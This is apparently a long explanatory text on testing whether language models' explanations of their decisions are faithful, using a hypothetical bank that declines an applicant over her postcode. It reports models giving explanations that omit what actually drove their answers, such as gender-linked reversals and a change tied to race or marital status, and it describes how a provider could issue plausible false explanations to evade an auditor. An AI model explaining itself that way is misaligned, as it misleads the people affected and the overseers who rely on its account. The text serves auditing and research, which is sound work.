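Zhao and Daumé tested three models on detecting fake reviews, using 1,600 hotel reviews from TripAdvisor and 2,000 product reviews from Amazon. Half of each set was genuine. They counted an explanation as inconsistent if its score was below 0 and consistent if it was above 2, a threshold from earlier work on the weight of evidence. Scores between 0 and 2 got neither label. A score of 2 means the explanation multiplies the odds of the answer by about 7.4, which would raise a probability of 0.60 to 0.92.

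| Model | Explanations with a score below 0 |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 75.4% |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 61.7% |

These models are small and old, and the researchers fine-tuned them for the task because models such as Llama 2 and Mistral started out barely better than guessing. After fine-tuning, the models scored 93–94% on F1, a standard accuracy measure. But the training examples contained reviews and correct labels without explanations, so the models may have learned to recognise subtle habits of wording in fake reviews while still explaining their answers with generic remarks about detail and tone. A current model answering an ordinary question without special training might do much better.

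The rule is also strict for a confident model. If the probability of the answer falls from 0.99 to 0.98, the score is −0.70, and the explanation counts as inconsistent even though the model remains almost certain. Adding any text between the review and the answer might cause a drop like this, because the models had learned to answer straight after the review.

Some of the results suggest this. When Zhao and Daumé sampled up to 80 explanations for each review, Mistral's best ones still averaged −2.1 on the hotel reviews and −2.8 on the product reviews. The extra text itself may have lowered Mistral's confidence, which seems at least as likely as Mistral being unable to write a single supportive explanation for a typical review. An auditor could check by scoring a control text, such as a neutral summary of Ana's file. If the summary also scored −2, that would be the model's normal reaction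 to extra text, and the auditor should measure explanations against −2 instead of zero.

The scores also depend on the wording of the prompt. Zhao and Daumé scored the explanations with three prompt formats and compared the rankings using Kendall's correlation, which is based on how often two rankings put a pair of items in the same order. The confidence intervals ran from 0.21–0.33 for the least similar formats to 0.52–0.60 for the most similar. They call the scores "relatively robust", but correlations in that range mean that two formats agree on which of two explanations is better only about 60–80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This level of agreement is good enough to compare large groups of explanations, but it is weak support for a finding about Ana's letter alone.

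### Supportive but untrue

PEX measures how much an explanation raises a model's confidence in its own answer, so a false explanation can score well. If the bank's model wrote that Ana had missed six loan payments last year, this would make the model far more confident in "decline", even if her file mentioned no missed payments. "Her debts are too high" would probably score well too, even though her postcode decided the case.

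An explanation can also score well without giving a reason. The sentence "This application should be declined" would raise the probability of "decline", so an auditor should remove sentences that only state the verdict before scoring the rest.

Zhao and Daumé also treat every inconsistent explanation as unfaithful. That is right for an explanation that fits both answers equally well, but a negative score can have other causes. Suppose the model's decision to decline Ana depended on one strong point against her and two mild points in her favour. A complete explanation would mention all three, and including the favourable points might slightly lower the model's confidence in its decision. A bank that selected explanations by their PEX scores could end up with letters that left out everything in the applicant's favour.

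### Comparing what the answer and the explanation depend on

PEX would not show that Ana's postcode decided her case, but an attribution score might. Parcalabescu and Frank developed one called CC-SHAP. It uses Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory and divide a result fairly among the players who produced it. In CC-SHAP, the players are the words of the input, and the result is the probability of an output.

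In an invented example of the calculation, Ana's file has two fields. The auditor hides parts of the file and records the probability that the model answers "decline".

| What the model sees | Probability of "decline" |
|---|---|
| Neither field | 0.20 |
| Debts only | 0.30 |
| Postcode only | 0.70 |
| Both fields | 0.90 |

Adding the debts raises the probability by 0.10 if the postcode is hidden and by 0.20 if it is visible, so their Shapley value is the average, 0.15. Adding the postcode raises the probability by 0.50 if the debts are hidden and by 0.60 if they are visible, so its Shapley value is 0.55. The two values add up to 0.70, which is the difference in probability between hiding both fields and showing both.

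The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of words. A file of 50 words has about a quadrillion, so Parcalabescu and Frank estimate the values from a sample of roughly twice as many combinations as there are words, or 101 in this case.

They calculate the contribution of each input word to the answer, then its contribution to each word of the explanation, and combine the latter into one set of values for the whole explanation. Finally, they compare the two sets using cosine similarity. If aᵢ is the contribution of word i to the answer and bᵢ its contribution to the explanation, the score is:

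CC-SHAP = Σ aᵢbᵢ / ( √Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ² )

The score is 1 if the two sets are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they are exactly opposed. The method needs no edited questions and no judge model, works for chains of thought as well as post-hoc explanations, and shows the auditor which words caused a low score. Researchers still use it. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), for example, applied it to models whose weights had been compressed to save memory.

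Parcalabescu and Frank compared CC-SHAP with other tests on 11 models. For post-hoc explanations, average scores on three of the tasks were between −0.19 and 0.25. The chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral scored higher than the versions without chat training, but model size made no clear difference. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) used another method, activation patching, which replaces values inside a model to see which ones affect its output, and found a similar advantage for models with alignment training.

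It is hard to say whether an average of 0.25 is bad, because nobody knows what a perfectly faithful explanation would score. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* offers an indirect check by pairing faithful explanations with unfaithful ones. In one task, a model counts the fruits among "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit". The researchers tell one version of the model to treat countertops as fruit and grapes as furniture. That version still answers two, but an explanation that counts the grape is now unfaithful. A good metric should give it a lower score than an explanation that counts the countertop.

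Across four tasks and two models, CC-SHAP picked the faithful post-hoc explanation between 34.5% and 89.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both extremes came from a task about analogies, where the changes to the models' knowledge often seem not to have worked. On the other three tasks, the range was 46.6% to 56.0%. CC-SHAP did better than the two other post-hoc tests in the study, but those give yes-or-no verdicts and so usually rated both explanations the same. The study did not test PEX.

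A near-chance result is less surprising given that the score compares only which input words the explanation and the answer draw on, not what the explanation says about them. "Her debts are too high" and "her debts are manageable" both draw on the debt figures, so they could get similar scores. Even "we did not consider her postcode" might score well if the postcode had decided the case, because the model would need the postcode field to write that sentence.

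### Ranking five explanations of the same answer

CC-SHAP takes about four minutes per example, which is why Parcalabescu and Frank used only 100 examples per task. Admoni and colleagues built a much larger collection, the Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank. It contains over 85,000 decisions by two Llama models on multiple-choice questions and 428,000 explanations, about five for each decision. At that rate, scoring all the explanations with CC-SHAP would have taken one machine more than three years.

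They used two faster attribution methods, LIME and Layer Integrated Gradients (LIG). LIME fitted a simple linear formula to the model's outputs on 500 altered copies of each input. LIG moved in small steps from a blank input to the real one and added up how sensitive the output was to each word along the way.

Admoni and colleagues compared the results using both cosine similarity and Spearman's rank correlation, which ignores the size of each contribution and looks only at the order:

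Spearman = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / ( m(m² − 1) )

Here m is the number of words and dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of word i. Suppose four words in Ana's file rank 1, 2, 3, 4 by their influence on the answer and 2, 1, 4, 3 by their influence on the explanation. Each word's two ranks differ by one, so the squared differences add up to 4, and the correlation is 1 − 24/60 = 0.6.

The two measures gave very different results for the same explanations. These are the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average scores on a set of common-sense questions, computed with LIME and multiplied by 100.

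| | Worst of five | Mean | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 5.07 | 18.47 | 31.76 |
| Cosine | 7.70 | 8.18 | 8.67 |

Admoni and colleagues conclude that rank correlation separates good explanations from bad ones better than cosine similarity does. In one of their examples, the smaller Llama model chose "windy", mainly because of the words "sails" and "windy". The best explanation (0.25) said that wind fills the sails, while the worst (0.08) focused on calm seas. Cosine similarity does worse because it depends on the size of the contributions. If one or two words have very large values in every explanation, the scores will be nearly the same regardless of the other words' values.

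This may also explain why CC-SHAP's scores barely changed when Parcalabescu and Frank ran it three times on one task, even though the models wrote different explanations each time. They count this as a strength and call it robustness. But CC-SHAP uses cosine similarity, and its scores may be stable because they are insensitive to changes in the explanation.

An auditor should still not rely on rank correlation alone, because it weights the order of two trivial words as heavily as the order of the two most important ones. Two invented explanations of Ana's refusal illustrate this problem.

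| | Postcode | Debts | Income | Time in job | Spearman | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence on the answer | 10 | 3 | 2 | 1 | | |
| Influence on explanation A | 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.96 |
| Influence on explanation B | 3 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.60 |

Explanation A depends mainly on the postcode, as the answer does, and differs only in the minor fields. Explanation B depends mainly on the debts, which is the kind of mismatch the auditor is looking for, yet it has the higher rank correlation with the answer. In a long file, one such swap would lower the correlation even less. It would be safer to report both measures and to check separately whether the same words have the most influence on the answer and the explanation.

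The gap between best and worst may also partly reflect measurement noise. If the five explanations were equally good and their rankings of 75 input words varied only at random, the best and worst correlations would typically lie about 0.27 apart, which is the gap in the table. A second attribution method should help to show whether the differences are real, because a better explanation ought to score higher under both. On 10,880 questions, LIME and LIG chose the same best explanation about 20% of the time, and about 60% of their top three overlapped. Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement, but choosing explanations at random would give the same figures. LIME's rankings can't be pure noise, since training a model on them raised its LIME scores on new questions. But the training barely improved its scores under other attribution methods.

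### When attribution methods disagree

Disagreement of this kind is common. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between methods was below 0.5. The paper argues that much of this disagreement is expected because the methods measure different things. Before reporting a real disagreement, an auditor should check that both methods explain the same output, divide the input into the same units, and represent a missing word in the same way. The auditor should also run each method with more samples to see how much of the difference is sampling error.

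In a credit-risk example from *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features, but LIME ranked home ownership first and SHAP ranked it eleventh. An auditor using LIME would conclude that an explanation citing home ownership had named the main reason, while an auditor using SHAP would suspect that the explanation was wrong. According to the study, averaging the two rankings does not help because the result does not represent a consensus.

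When inputs carry overlapping information, their importance rankings are unstable even with a single method. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives the example of "very" and "good", which together convey how positive a sentence is. In its test of ten slightly altered copies of a model, the copies' rankings of the words in a sentence correlated at only 0.64 on average. These rankings used attention, a cruder measure of importance than SHAP, but the bank's auditor would face a similar problem. If Ana's file gave her debt payments both in euros and as a share of her income, either figure could rank as the more important.

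Agreement between methods also doesn't prove that they are right. Xie (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared several methods on the internal features of GPT-2 Small, a very small model, as it classified sentences as positive or negative. The methods correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80. But when Xie switched features off or strengthened them and measured the effect on the output, most of the methods' rankings matched the effects poorly. An auditor who finds that the postcode matters to the answer but not to the explanation should therefore change the postcode and see whether the answer changes.

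### The access each score needs

All these scores need more than ordinary query access, but the requirements differ a lot.

| Score | What the auditor must be able to do | Work involved |
|---|---|---|
| PEX, as used in the experiments | Read the probabilities of both answers | One request with the explanation and one without |
| CC-SHAP | Read the probability of every word of a fixed text while hiding parts of the input | About 4 minutes per example |
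| LIME version | The same | 500 altered inputs for the answer and 500 for each explanation |
| LIG version | Use the model's weights | 25 steps for each text |

PEX costs by far the least to run, but the probabilities it needs can be hard to get. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash returned none, although Gemini 2.5 Flash had. A thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message that log probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer could get them with reasoning switched off, but not when also requiring replies in a fixed data format. These are individual users' reports about particular models, so an auditor would have to check whether the model being audited returns them.

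Switching reasoning off is a poor solution if the bank normally leaves it on, because the auditor would then be scoring a different system. With reasoning on, however, the probabilities would be hard to interpret. By the time the model writes "decline", its reasoning has usually determined the answer, so the probability of that word will be close to 1 with or without the explanation. To estimate how likely the model was to decline Ana, the auditor would need to run it many times, reasoning included, and count the refusals. Detecting a shift as small as 0.60 to 0.55 would take hundreds of runs.

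Randomness also causes problems for attribution. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) point out in *llmSHAP* that the guarantees behind Shapley values assume the same input always gives the same output. When a model's answers vary, some of those guarantees can fail, depending on how the auditor calculates the values.

Query access alone is enough to estimate attributions. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) prompted models to write a probability with each prediction from financial data, then calculated SHAP values from those probabilities to check the models' own explanations against them. The bank's auditor could do the same by altering fields in Ana's file and asking for a new probability each time. But a probability that a model writes is itself a kind of self-report and may not match how the model behaves. If the model puts Ana's chance of refusal at 60% but refuses her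 in nine runs out of ten, the auditor should not base attributions on the probabilities it writes.

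## Testing an explanation against the model's other decisions

If the bank's model gives a 35% debt limit as its reason for declining Ana, an auditor can use that limit to predict the model's answers for other applicants and count how many predictions are correct. This test needs only inputs and answers, so it works on models that return no probabilities. It can also expose a false explanation that the model gives every time, because predictions based on it will be wrong wherever the real reason leads to a different answer.

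*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures an explanation's faithfulness by how much it improves such predictions. Researchers have differed over which related inputs to use and what to compare the predictions with, and both choices affect how good the explanations look.

### Counting correct expectations

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, proposed two measures, in work they first released in 2023. A reader sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation. The reader then guesses how the model will answer a set of counterfactuals, which are inputs that differ from the original in one or a few respects. Where the explanation gives no basis for a guess, the reader makes none. The first measure is the share of guesses that turn out right:

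simulation precision = correct guesses / all guesses that the explanation makes possible

The second, simulation generality, is how varied those counterfactuals are. An explanation needs both. "We decline anyone with exactly Ana's income, debts, job and postcode" might have perfect precision, but it applies to hardly anyone else. A reader told only that "her overall profile is too risky" can't guess any of the model's other decisions.

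The researchers had language models write the counterfactuals, and tested models including GPT-4 on answering questions that require several facts and judging which replies people would prefer. Precision was low and unrelated to how plausible the explanations were, so training a model to win human approval may not make its explanations more accurate.

Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, adapted the measure to free text, where a model's exact words can't be predicted. They split each explanation into small units, such as "include the key event", and checked how many appeared in the model's output for a new input. For GPT-4 Turbo, precision was 0.81–0.89 when it summarised news and 0.51–0.59 when it gave medical suggestions. The medical figures are less certain because the program split the explanations correctly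 only 57% of the time.

The high score for news is easy to get, since almost any summary will include the key event. Precision has the same weakness in other tasks. If the bank's model declines 80% of applicants, a reader who ignores the explanations and always guesses "decline" will be right 80% of the time. Hase, Zhang and colleagues had already used a better test in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020), measuring how much more accurate the reader's guesses become with the explanation than without it.

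### Planting a reason in the input

In another kind of test, an auditor adds something to Ana's file that should not affect the decision, such as a note that the branch manager expects an approval. If the model's answer changes from "decline" to "approve" and its new explanation does not mention the note, the explanation has left out the reason for the change. Turpin's experiments with hidden biases used this method.

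*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) presents two tests. The first uses an editing program to insert reasons into an input and looks for cases where the prediction changes but the explanation does not reflect the insertion. The second builds a new input from the reasons in the explanation and checks whether the model gives the same answer. For Ana, the new input would be a file containing little besides her debt figures. If the model approved it, her debts alone could not have been enough for a refusal, although a model may also react oddly to a file with most of its fields missing.

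In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, did not always mention planted cues either. But these tests work only when the cue changes the answer, and newer models increasingly ignore such cues. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls this the "vanishing signal problem". It quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company acknowledged that it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

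An auditor who finds that a model ignores the branch manager's note has not learned how it treats postcodes. The method is still useful when the auditor suspects a particular factor and that factor does influence the model. For example, the auditor can change Ana's postcode and read the new explanation.

### Normalized Simulatability Gain

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* proposes a measure, Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), that does not depend on tricking the model. The calculation takes four steps.

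1. The reference model, whose explanations are under test, reads a case and gives an answer and an explanation.
2. The researchers select a counterfactual, in this case a similar record from the same dataset.
3. A second model, the predictor, reads the original case, the reference model's answer and the counterfactual. It predicts how the reference model will answer the counterfactual, once without the explanation and once with it.
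4. The reference model answers the counterfactual, and the researchers score both predictions.

Over many cases, this gives two accuracy figures, which the researchers combine as follows:

NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.78. The improvement is 0.08 out of a possible 0.30, so NSG is 0.08/0.30, or about 0.27, which means the explanations removed about 27% of the predictor's errors. A score of 1 means that every prediction became correct, 0 means that accuracy did not change, and a negative score means that accuracy fell. An improvement from 0.90 to 0.98 is also 0.08, but it removes 80% of the errors, so NSG is 0.80.

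The researchers took 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets. Six cover heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, income, and bank customers' responses to a marketing campaign. Paired cases in these six datasets differ in at most two features, such as age and education. The seventh dataset consists of dilemmas about self-driving cars.

Using existing records avoids absurd combinations of features. When the researchers tried an earlier method that changes one feature at a time, it produced a patient in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later. However, the employee records are synthetic and a program generated the dilemmas, so not all the data describe real people.

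The study tested 18 reference models in January 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. Five predictors read the explanations, so that the results would not depend on any one predictor's quirks. The reference models gave a detailed assessment and a list of the most important factors, sometimes before the answer and sometimes after it. The results therefore mix explanations given after the answer with reasons that could have influenced it.

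### Results for 18 models

Explanations improved the predictions for every reference model. These are five of the results, averaged over the predictors.

| Reference model | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
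| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |

Small models had both the lowest and the highest scores. The very smallest explained themselves poorly, but beyond a modest size, scores showed no clear trend, and extra reasoning made little difference. For the Qwen 3 models, the explanations written for users were more helpful than the chains of thought, which were over five times as long. The predictors may have had trouble finding the relevant parts in the longer text.

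In the study, explanations removed 33–36% of the three weaker predictors' errors, but only 23–24% of those made by GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Without explanations, the weaker predictors tended to expect the reference model's answer to change too often. When it had stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a different answer in 30–39% of cases, and explanations roughly halved that rate. An experienced auditor who already knew that small differences seldom reverse a decision would probably gain less.

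Average NSG varied even more by subject, from 42.8% for diabetes to 6.0% for the self-driving dilemmas. Some models' explanations made predictions about the dilemmas worse, and Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%. In a smaller trial with questions about social stereotypes, two models scored 9.4% and 2.9%. Explanations may therefore be least informative when auditors use them to look for discrimination.

### Explanations written by another model

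Any sensible paragraph about a case might help a predictor, even if it doesn't describe how the reference model decided. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one written by a model that had given the same answer but came from a different family.

The models' own explanations scored higher than the substitutes in all five families. The gap was largest for GPT-5 (35.9% against 31.7%) and smallest for Gemma 3 (35.0% against 33.2%).

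One pair of cases shows how a model's own explanation can help predict its other decisions. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2 mainly cited her short time there, while Sonnet stressed her low salary in an entry-level job, given her age and degree. In the counterfactual, she had a postgraduate education and had been at the company for three to five years. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors got both answers right when they were given the answering model's own explanation, and both wrong when they were given the other model's.

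The study concludes that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. But the substitutes produced about nine tenths of the gain, so most of the benefit came from information that an outsider could have supplied. The rest of the gain could also arise without self-knowledge. A model that generally treats short service as a reason people leave will tend to cite short service and decide accordingly. Its explanation would then predict its decisions better than another model's would, even if it had no access to how it made the particular decision it was explaining.

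### Explanations that misled every predictor

The study calls a pair's explanation highly misleading if all five predictors read it and gave the wrong answer. Among the ten models for which the study gives figures, the share of these explanations ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B. The definition does not require the predictors to have been right without the explanation, so it includes some cases that were simply hard to predict.

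In one example, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should continue into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing on a red signal. The women had the same occupations as the men. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that a car should generally keep to its course instead of swerving into people. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. That principle would have required the car to continue in both cases, but the model chose the option that killed the men each time. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same reversal.

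Each model answered each version only once, so chance might explain one of the reversals, though it is less likely to explain both. An auditor would run both versions many times to find out whether gender was the cause.

A case from the income data is closer to the bank's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman who worked as a manager earned more than $50,000. Its explanation relied mainly on her occupation and discussed the gender pay gap, but did not mention race or marital status. When the description changed to a black, divorced woman with the same job, Sonnet predicted that she earned less. The explanation had omitted something that mattered, but an auditor would have to change race and marital status separately to find out which.

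Such cases do not seem to be part of a general pattern of hiding bias. In the income data, explanations were 1.6 times as likely to be highly misleading when education changed as when it did not. Changes in race, sex or age made almost no difference. The models apparently had the most trouble explaining how they weighed complicated but legitimate factors. But these results are averages over many models and cases, and a bank could not use them to excuse a model that treated one group of applicants as Sonnet treated the woman in this example.

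Some errors are unavoidable because a model does not always give the same answer. The researchers estimated that a perfect predictor, which always chose the model's most common answer, would score 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 35.6% and 34.9% for their explanations. By this estimate, randomness accounts for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from 100% and a seventh of Gemma's. The study's general figure of 5–15% for inconsistency is lower than the estimate for Qwen, perhaps because it is a share of all predictions rather than of errors.

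### Asking a model what would change its answer

An auditor can also ask the model to supply the counterfactual. Ana might be told that she would have been approved with debt payments of €800 a month. The Court of Justice suggested that lenders might give applicants this kind of information. The auditor can easily check the claim by running the altered file through the model.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked such claims exhaustively in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, using simplified tasks with two to four features so that they could run a model on every possible input. In the income task, for example, 80 ages and 24 levels of education make 1,920 possible people. They therefore knew exactly where each model's answer changed, and could compare the model's proposed change with the smallest one that would have worked.

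When the researchers asked only for a change that would reverse the answer, the seven models usually found one, but they changed far more than necessary. To get a house price above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset, with the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, in 46% of cases. This is like telling Ana that she would have been approved with no debts and four times her income. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little. In the income task, the share of proposals that reversed the answer fell from 97% to 36%.

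The researchers ruled out some simple causes of the failures. One model's answers were stable, with 91% of its failed proposals still failing under all 50 rewordings of the task. O3 also made no mistakes in a separate test of identifying the smallest of several changes. More likely, the models fail because they don't try to predict their own answers to the altered input. A DeepSeek model never tried to do so in 30 chains of thought. Instructing it to make this prediction raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

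Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven open-weight models on a wider range of tasks. In one task, a model had to revise an arithmetic problem about a box of sweets so that it would answer 25. The correct answer to the revised problem was 22, and the model answered 26. This failure may reflect poor arithmetic more than poor self-knowledge. Models also behaved differently when the earlier conversation was still in their context. One model's success rate on the mathematics problems rose from 0% to 86%, presumably because the conversation included the target answer. An auditor should therefore test each proposed change in a new conversation.

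*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, September 2026) is more favourable. It compared ten models of different sizes on film reviews and pairs of sentences. Each doubling in size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. The results of the three studies vary widely with the task.

| Study | What the model had to change | Proposals that produced the intended answer |
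|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues | A person's age or education, by any amount | 97% on average |
| Mayne and colleagues | The same, by as little as possible | 36% on average |
| Dehghanighobadi and colleagues | A yes-or-no decision, such as whether to grant a loan | 33–90% |
| Dehghanighobadi and colleagues | A mathematics problem | 0–13% |
| Kalyvas and colleagues | A film review, smallest models | 3–17% |
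| Kalyvas and colleagues | A film review, largest models | 82–96% |

The success with film reviews does not show that large models can identify where their own decisions change, because replacing "dull" with "engaging" would change almost any reader's judgment of the review. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close the edited text was to the original, but they could not check whether a smaller edit would have worked. They also found that asking a model to identify the decisive words first made its edits look more like human reasoning but often made them less effective.

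The bank can easily fix this. Before it tells Ana what would have led to an approval, its software can run the altered file through the model and, if the model still declines it, try a larger change. The bank's statement would then be true because the bank had tested it, even if the model can't accurately predict its own decisions.

### How the choice of test cases changes the result

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, held the explanations fixed and varied the counterfactual follow-up questions. They started from yes-or-no general-knowledge questions. Language models wrote some of the follow-up questions, and the researchers made others by editing the original questions in specific ways. In one part of the study, 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers, with 100 predictions for each kind of follow-up question in each condition. The table shows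 four of the seven kinds.

| Follow-up question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts an assumption in the original | 36% | 40% |
| Related question written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Adds a relevant fact | 76% | 82% |
| Changes a quantity, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |

The kind of question affected accuracy far more than the explanation did. Across all seven kinds, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% with explanations, a difference of 14 correct predictions out of 700 that could easily be chance. Yet participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some gave up a correct guess because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer.

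Language models acting as readers gained much more, about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. Part of this gain may be an artefact of the scoring. Without explanations, the weaker model was right on only 40.5% of one set, which is worse than chance. These models could decline to guess, and the score probably counted that as an error, so an explanation could raise the score just by making a model more likely to answer.

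Test cases can also differ too much from the original. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* discusses a model that answers that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea, and gives both weights in its explanation. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, the reader needs to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which was irrelevant to the original question. In the paper's experiments, NSG fell as the test cases became less similar to the original.

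The greater danger in auditing the bank's model is that the suspected factor rarely changes across a realistic set of cases. Suppose the model's explanations always cite debts, but the postcode strongly affects its decisions. If an auditor compares 1,000 pairs of files and the postcode differs in only 100 of them, the other 900 pairs can't show its effect.

| Pairs | Number | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | NSG |
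|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same postcode | 900 | 70% | 80% | 0.33 |
| Different postcode | 100 | 70% | 40% | −1.00 |
| All | 1,000 | 70% | 76% | 0.20 |

An overall score of 0.20 is within the range of the 18 real models, so it would not alarm the auditor. But the score for the 100 pairs with different postcodes shows that the explanations are badly misleading on the point at issue. An auditor should therefore report results separately for every feature that could stand in for a protected characteristic. If too few natural pairs vary that feature, the auditor should construct more.

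### The value of a partial gain

Explanations can help people predict a model's decisions even when the model cannot name the smallest change that would reverse its answer. If the bank's model explains that Ana's debts are too high, an auditor can reasonably predict that it will approve a similar applicant with half her debts. For that prediction, the explanation only has to identify the right factor and direction. To name the smallest sufficient change, the model must also know whether it would start to approve Ana when her debts fall to 38% of her income or to 33%, and an error of one percentage point makes the claim false.

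The two tests also use different standards. NSG counts any improvement over a predictor without explanations, while a proposed change either reverses the model's answer or doesn't. A model's explanations could remove a third of a predictor's errors, and the model could still usually fail when asked for the smallest change that would reverse its answer.

Cutting prediction errors by about a third is useful but leaves many. In 1,000 related cases, predictors would get about 275 of GPT-5.2's answers wrong without explanations and about 180 wrong with them. If the explanations from the bank's model were equally helpful, its auditor could use them to decide which files to test next, but could not rely on them to describe how the bank would treat applicants whose files nobody had run through the model.

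When the auditor can run the model on a file, the model's actual answer is better evidence than any prediction of it. Explanations matter most for cases the auditor cannot test, such as next year's applicants, or when queries are limited. If the auditor does not trust the provider to supply genuine answers and explanations, the number of queries needed becomes a separate problem.

The study's comparison may also overstate how much explanations help, because the predictors without explanations saw only one earlier decision by the reference model. A bank's auditor may have hundreds, and could fit a simple statistical model to them that predicts new decisions fairly well. The researchers did not measure how much explanations would improve those predictions. That comparison would be worth making in an audit, because explanations that don't improve the predictions only restate the record of past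 decisions in a more readable form.

The model's stated confidence could help an auditor decide which explanations to use. When Claude Opus 4.5 reported high confidence, its explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 16.8 percentage points, compared with 8.9 points when it reported medium confidence. The other proprietary models showed the same pattern. But confidence did not indicate whether the answers were correct. Across all 18 models, 57% of high-confidence answers were correct, compared with 58% of medium-confidence answers. A high-confidence explanation could therefore help an auditor predict how the model would treat the next applicant, but the stated confidence would not indicate whether either decision was correct.

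All these results come from models that had no obvious reason to mislead. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* leaves open whether explanations would be as informative if a model had an incentive to conceal how it decides. Developers could create such an incentive by accident, for example by rewarding the bank's model for explanations that compliance staff approve.

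## How many queries an outside auditor needs

A bank that wanted to hide its use of postcodes could make every refusal letter cite debts instead, because it chooses the model, writes the instructions and runs the software that sends the letters. An auditor with only query access sees an answer and an explanation for each file, and must judge from these whether the explanations are honest. Theorists have calculated that this takes anywhere from a single file to more files than any bank will ever process, depending mainly on whether the bank tells the truth and how many other cases each explanation covers.

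### The bouncer problem

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares the provider to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour. Admitting this would be illegal, so the bouncer invents a reason each person is likely to accept.

In the formal version, the bouncer is a classifier C, a program that gives every file one of two answers. Each file contains legitimate facts, which the provider is willing to cite, and discriminatory facts, which it wants to hide. A classifier is legitimate if changing the discriminatory facts never changes its answer. Writing l for the legitimate facts, and d and d′ for any two sets of discriminatory facts, this means:

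C(l, d) = C(l, d′) for every l, d and d′

In the bouncer problem, the auditor sends in some files, receives an answer and an explanation for each, and must decide whether C is legitimate.

Le Merrer and Trédan restrict how the provider can lie. Its explanation must be true of the person and must fit the answer, so the bouncer can't blame white shoes when the guest is wearing black ones. They also assume that an honest explanation works as a general rule, so if white shoes really explain one refusal, the bouncer refuses everyone in white shoes. A guest who can see that his own shoes are white still can't check how the bouncer treats everyone else.

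A dishonest provider can exploit this with what the paper calls a public relations attack:

1. It decides the case with its real classifier, C, using any facts it likes.
2. It finds another classifier, C′, that ignores the hidden facts and gives the same answer in this one case.
3. It sends the person C's answer with an explanation of C′.

A suitable C′ always exists because it has to match only one answer. At worst, the provider can use a rule that refuses anyone with exactly Ana's legitimate facts and accepts everybody else. It will usually have better options, because half of all legitimate classifiers agree with whatever the bank decided about Ana. Each legitimate classifier that refuses her has an opposite that accepts her.

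A single explanation is therefore never enough for an auditor to detect a hidden ground. If the bank had honestly used C′, it would have sent Ana the same refusal and explanation, so the auditor cannot tell from her letter which classifier decided her case.

### Two files that differ only in what the provider hides

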